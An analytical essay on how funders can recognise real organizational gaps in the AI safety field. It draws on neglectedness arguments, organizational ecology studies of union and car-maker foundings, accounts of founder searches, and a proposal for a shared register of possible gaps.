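It is hard to know which signs of an organizational gap to trust, and two theories help explain why. Effective altruists have argued that an extra dollar usually does the most good where others have spent little. Sociologists who study organizations have found that people seldom start organizations of a kind that is still rare.

### The case for neglected areas

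The argument for neglected areas assumes that each extra dollar in an area does less good than the one before. The total value of spending R dollars in an area is usually modeled as k × ln(R), where k is the area's importance, so one more dollar adds about k/R. If two areas are equally important and one receives $5 million a year while the other receives $50 million, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in the one with less funding.

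80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) illustrated the argument with animal suffering, using the same factor of ten. The charity concluded that neglect should count for something in choosing a cause, but wasn't sure how much compared with other considerations.

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt explained why a field's total benefit might grow with the logarithm of spending. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost $1 million and ten that cost $10 million, all equally valuable. If people start with the cheapest, the first ten cost $1 million in total, the next ten $10 million and the last ten $100 million, so each group costs ten times as much as the one before for the same benefit. The pattern roughly holds even if people know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. In one such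 example, raising total spending from 200 to 1,000 units cut the value of an extra unit to about a quarter of what it had been, compared with a fifth under a logarithm.

Cotton-Barratt's reasoning is weakest for areas with no organizations, which the theory is supposed to favour. He warned that the approximation can break down near the beginning of a field, and at R = 0 the formula makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. He also assumed many separate problems, none far more valuable than the rest. But some gaps are a single project, such as a crisis channel between two governments, which may be worth nothing if it is only half built.

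The tenfold advantage also depends on finding someone to do the work. Suppose a funder has a 10 percent chance of finding a founder for the $5 million area, while the $50 million area has teams ready to start. A dollar set aside for the smaller area is then worth 10 × 0.1, or the same as a dollar in the larger one. This calculation assumes the money is lost if the search fails. In practice the funder can spend it elsewhere and loses only its staff's time, but Coefficient Giving says it is short of staff time.

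Nobody knows the real chance of finding a founder. In 2023 Ben Snodin led a team at Rethink Priorities that tried to start new projects to reduce risks from AI. The team listed about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, looked for founders for four, and was about to launch one, which would prepare university students for careers in US policy. If a funder could find founders for one project in four, the neglected area in the example would still be 2.5 times better. But the team ran a full search for only one of its four ideas, so this is very weak evidence.

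### Criticisms of the heuristic

The first people to work in a neglected area have to learn the subject without earlier work to build on. For this reason, saulius, in *A cause can be too neglected*, now thinks neglect is a disadvantage as well as an advantage. saulius had earlier counted it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes. If set-up takes $1 million, a $300,000 pilot may achieve nothing in an area where $3 million would do a lot of good.

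According to *Neglectedness is not enough*, an EA Forum post, the neglectedness heuristic only works if an area is neglected for reasons unrelated to its importance and tractability. Neglect is evidence against an area if well-informed donors with similar aims have examined it and declined to fund it, but not if none of them has looked. The post adds that the reason for the neglect should inform the kind of work people do. Treaty verification has no customer, for instance, so a promise to buy verification devices might help more than another paper about them.

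### How existing organizations affect new ones

Organizational ecology is a branch of sociology that studies whole populations of organizations, such as all of a country's newspapers. In *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, Hannan and Freeman (1987) examined 479 foundings of American national labor unions between 1836 and 1985. They expected each existing union to make new foundings easier by making the idea of a union more familiar and training people who could start another. But they also expected unions to compete for organizers, members and patrons, which would make new foundings harder as the number of unions grew.

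Their basic formula for the founding rate is:

λ = N^α × exp(βN² + π′x)

Here N is the number of unions, x stands for outside conditions, and π measures the effects of x. If α is positive and β is negative, the rate first rises with N and then falls. In the fullest model, which adds recent foundings and immigration, α was 0.423 and β was −0.000021. The rate peaks where α/N + 2βN = 0, so N = √(−α/2β), or about 100 unions. The rate there was about twice the rate at ten unions. At 260 unions, it was back to roughly the ten-union level.

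*Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* (Carroll, 1996) reports that most studies of other populations have found a similar pattern. The explanation is less certain. Some sociologists object that researchers infer public acceptance from the number of organizations instead of measuring it. Carroll replies that nobody can now measure what people took for granted a century ago. Still, the early rise could come mostly from unions training future founders, which would matter to a funder choosing between publicity and fellowships.

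The formula gives a founding rate of zero for an empty area, but this comes from its mathematical form, not from evidence. Hannan and Freeman began their count with the first unions and suggested that new kinds of organization may arise for different reasons. Their results suggest that the second and third organizations are easier to start than the first. Going from one union to ten multiplies the founding rate by about 2.6, other things being equal. The size of this effect shouldn't be applied to AI safety, but its direction probably can be. A funder who pays for the first organization of its kind may also make the next few more likely, which is a reason to accept a higher risk of failure.

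The rate at which organizations are founded in an area doesn't reliably show how much the area needs them. Carroll notes that young industries often resemble social movements, full of people devoted to a cause. Scholars once explained movements by the severity of a social problem, with results Carroll calls "spectacularly unsuccessful". Researchers now give more weight to how well a group is already organized and what resources it can gather. This fits AI safety, where fellowships have multiplied much faster than bodies that investigate incidents.

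### Seven signs compared

The table compares seven signs with cases from the field's history. The last column is a judgement rather than a measurement, because there are few cases for each sign and the table includes only cases that someone has written about.

| Sign | A case it got right | A false alarm or a miss | How reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the map does the task | No policy institute was among the five organizations listed in 2015; GovAI and CSET followed | Snodin's team found a crowded area where its research had suggested a gap | Low |
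| Many rejected applicants | Graduates of the Cambridge course had no next step until MATS began | MATS turned down about 2,000 people in a summer, while employers lacked senior staff | Low |
| Few good replies to a funder's call | Treaty verification still had few builders in 2026 | Technical safety research seemed short of good grants in 2024, before giving tripled | Fairly low |
| Experts list the task | Support for whistleblowers, proposed in 2022 | The surveys of 2015 and 2016 missed outside evaluation | Medium |
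| An outside shock | The chip export controls of 2022 created demand for compute researchers | Congress's alarm in 2023 led to the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025 | Medium |
| A side project outgrows its host | ARC Evals became METR | Elicit grew out of Ought, but not because alignment research needed more room | High, but late |
| A user asks for the service | The UK institute contracted Apollo to build evaluations | Researchers needed human data, but a company already sold it | High, if the user would pay |

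### Maps and experts' lists

A gap on a map of the field often means that the map is incomplete. Snodin's team had done what it thought was a fairly thorough investigation before it discovered how many groups already worked in one area. Small organizations are especially easy to miss. Carroll and a colleague found that a rule excluding makers of fewer than ten cars a year would have left out Buick, Packard and Olds Motor Works, because their early operations were tiny. By contrast, the Williamson Motor Car Company, which had $100,000 in capital in 1907, would have looked like a serious competitor, though it never made a car. A map of AI safety from early 2022 could easily have left out MATS, which began with five fellows.

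Experts often know about work that has no website. Snodin's team ranked its ideas with a scoring system, but the team understood many of the projects poorly, and the scores hardly differed from its first impressions. Snodin later thought the team should have tried harder to understand the views of people at the centre of the field.

Even a well-informed expert may be wrong about how to fill a gap. Many of the ideas Snodin's team considered needed an existing group to take them on rather than a new organization. Experts also tend to list gaps in the field as they know it. In 2015, for example, few people had reason to ask for tests of abilities that no model yet had.

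### Rejected applicants and disappointing calls

Programmes can have high rejection rates even when there are enough places for everyone. Suppose 300 people each apply to the same ten programmes, and each programme has 30 places. Every programme rejects 90 percent of its applicants, even though there are 300 places in total. Counting the people rejected by every programme would show a shortage much more reliably, but programmes would have to compare their applicant lists.

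When MATS was founded, graduates of the Cambridge course had hardly any similar programme to apply to. That was much better evidence of a missing function than the number of people MATS now turns away, or the surplus talent that Marius Hobbhahn estimated in 2023.

A call may get a poor response because of how it was designed or run, rather than because suitable people are scarce. Favaloro's team found few technical grants ready to make in 2024, but found plenty once it had more staff and a large open call. Snodin's team, which was searching for founders, couldn't offer much financial security, and this may have deterred the most experienced candidates. An1lam, commenting on an earlier programme for founders, disputed its organizers' conclusions about what held founders back and complained that the programme had ended up looking like the community's usual activities. A funder can test this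 explanation by repeating a failed call with better pay or larger grants. If the second call also fails, a shortage of suitable people becomes more likely.

### Users and growing side projects

A request from a user is better evidence because the user has work to do and may have to pay for the service. But users can want a service without needing a new organization to provide it, as the graduates who investigated human data found.

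A paying user is strong evidence for a project, but the lack of a user is only weak evidence against it, because some gaps have no user who would ask for them to be filled. People who would benefit from a crisis channel don't know that a crisis is coming, and an AI company has little reason to request a harsher critic. If funders waited for customers, they would mostly pay for services that companies and governments already wanted.

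When a side project outgrows its host, its founders have usually shown that they can do the work and that somebody values it. Outgrowing a host is therefore an excellent sign that an organization could use more money, but it can't identify a task that nobody has begun. Projects also leave hosts for reasons unrelated to demand for their work. GovAI, for example, left Oxford after the university refused to let its director hold two jobs.

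### Outside shocks

Hannan and Freeman expected political crises to turn slow social change into bursts of new organizations. Several AI safety organizations began this way. Unlike a list of wanted projects, a crisis can bring a customer, a donor and public attention at once.

But existing organizations may absorb the new demand. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave American union organizing extensive legal protection. Union foundings did reach a second, smaller peak in the 1930s, but once Hannan and Freeman allowed for the number of unions and recent foundings, the founding rate from 1935 to 1954 was not clearly different from the rate before. Union membership grew very rapidly in an era when the number of unions stayed fairly stable. Likewise, people from existing organizations investigated the Hugging Face breach, and nobody had founded a permanent body for such work by December 2026.

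The alarm caused by a shock also fades. The Center for AI Policy started when Congress was alarmed and ran out of money before alarm rose again. A donor who funds an organization because of a shock should probably plan to support it through several quiet years.

### Attempts that nobody recorded

The cases in the table come mostly from organizations that survived long enough to have a history. Carroll and a colleague identified 2,149 American car producers between 1885 and 1981, along with more than 3,000 failed organized attempts to make cars. Someone who studied only the producers would have missed nearly three in five of all attempts. Singh and Lumsden (1990) noted that researchers on organizations usually leave such failed attempts out of their counts of foundings.

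Looking only at successes can make a useless sign look good. Suppose eight of ten successful organizations began after a user asked for their service. If a user had also asked for 80 of 100 projects that failed, a request would not help predict success. The field has stories about successes but hardly any figures for failures, so nobody can make this comparison for any of the seven signs.

Hannan and Freeman faced a related problem. To explain why some workers formed unions and others didn't, they would have needed a list of all the groups that could have formed one. They refused to work backwards from the groups that did, because this would have selected cases by their outcome. Studying the founders of AI safety organizations raises the same problem. Hobbhahn credits MATS with making Apollo possible, but nobody has followed similar people who had the same opportunity and didn't start an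 organization.

Snodin's account is unusually useful because it reports the ideas that didn't lead to a project, the staff time they took and the team's decision to no longer look for outside founders by default. Snodin very roughly estimated from the team's results that five full-time staff with similar skills would launch about two projects a year.

### A community's view of its own needs

People in a close community can also agree on a gap because they share the same beliefs. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues call the field an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They argue that its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. Each can affect which gaps people see, as when a forecast makes one danger seem urgent, people on a forum discuss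 what is missing, or a career adviser sends people to work on it. Shared beliefs may be why the FTX Future Fund's staff learned so little from their ideas competition, though perhaps they had already searched well.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the same research to warn of a monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers document and publish their work so that outsiders can challenge it. Funders could likewise publish the evidence for each gap they list, along with the name of whoever suggested it. Snodin is less worried about groupthink and thinks that central figures' knowledge of the field more than makes up for the risk. That may be true of technical questions, but it is less convincing for tasks such as lobbying or accident investigation, where the most experienced people work outside the field.

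*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how separate AI safety is from the neighbouring field of AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Across 6,442 conference papers from the two fields, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. The fields may be less separate than these figures suggest, because Roytburg and Miller sorted papers and authors by keywords, and 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had papers in both fields.

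In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro argue that the usual scope of AI safety determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in their abstracts and none made it central. Eleven percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

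Part of this result follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions. They told the model to put each paper in exactly one class and defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias would rarely count as safety. They acknowledge that the definitions were their main design decision. Their finding that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics depends less on the definitions. It suggests that the field may be slow to notice needs that researchers can find only by talking to the people an AI system affects.

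According to Silva and Oduro, most frontier AI companies' safety frameworks have no threshold at which discriminatory harm would require action, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover it. An auditor who checks only whether a company has followed its framework would usually have no reason to look for such harm.

Dividing the work between the two fields may make sense, but it means that a list of gaps depends on which field it comes from. If people who rarely work together independently ask for the same institution, their agreement is much better evidence of a gap than agreement between funders who used to be colleagues. Researchers in both fields, for example, need incident reports and want outsiders to be able to examine AI systems.

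### Records that would allow a real test

Funders could test the signs by keeping a shared register of possible gaps. Each entry would need to record:

- the task, described precisely enough for a stranger to tell later whether anyone was doing it;
- who proposed it, when, and where they had heard of it;
- which of the seven signs were present at the time;
- every attempt to fill it, including failed founder searches, rejected applications and projects that a host closed;
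- whether anyone was doing the task adequately after one, three and five years, according to an assessor who hadn't seen the list of signs.

The register would also have to include tasks that showed none of the signs. Otherwise it could show how often a sign was wrong but not how often the signs missed a gap.

A register alone couldn't show whether active grantmaking works, because grantmakers will choose the projects they think most likely to succeed. A funder with 20 equally promising projects and enough staff to seek founders for ten could pick the ten at random, then compare the two groups a few years later. If people were working on five of the chosen projects and two of the others, the difference could easily be luck. With 50 projects in each group and the same proportions, 25 against 10, luck would be an unlikely explanation. No single funder has published a list of 100 comparable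 gaps, so several would have to agree on definitions and pool their results.
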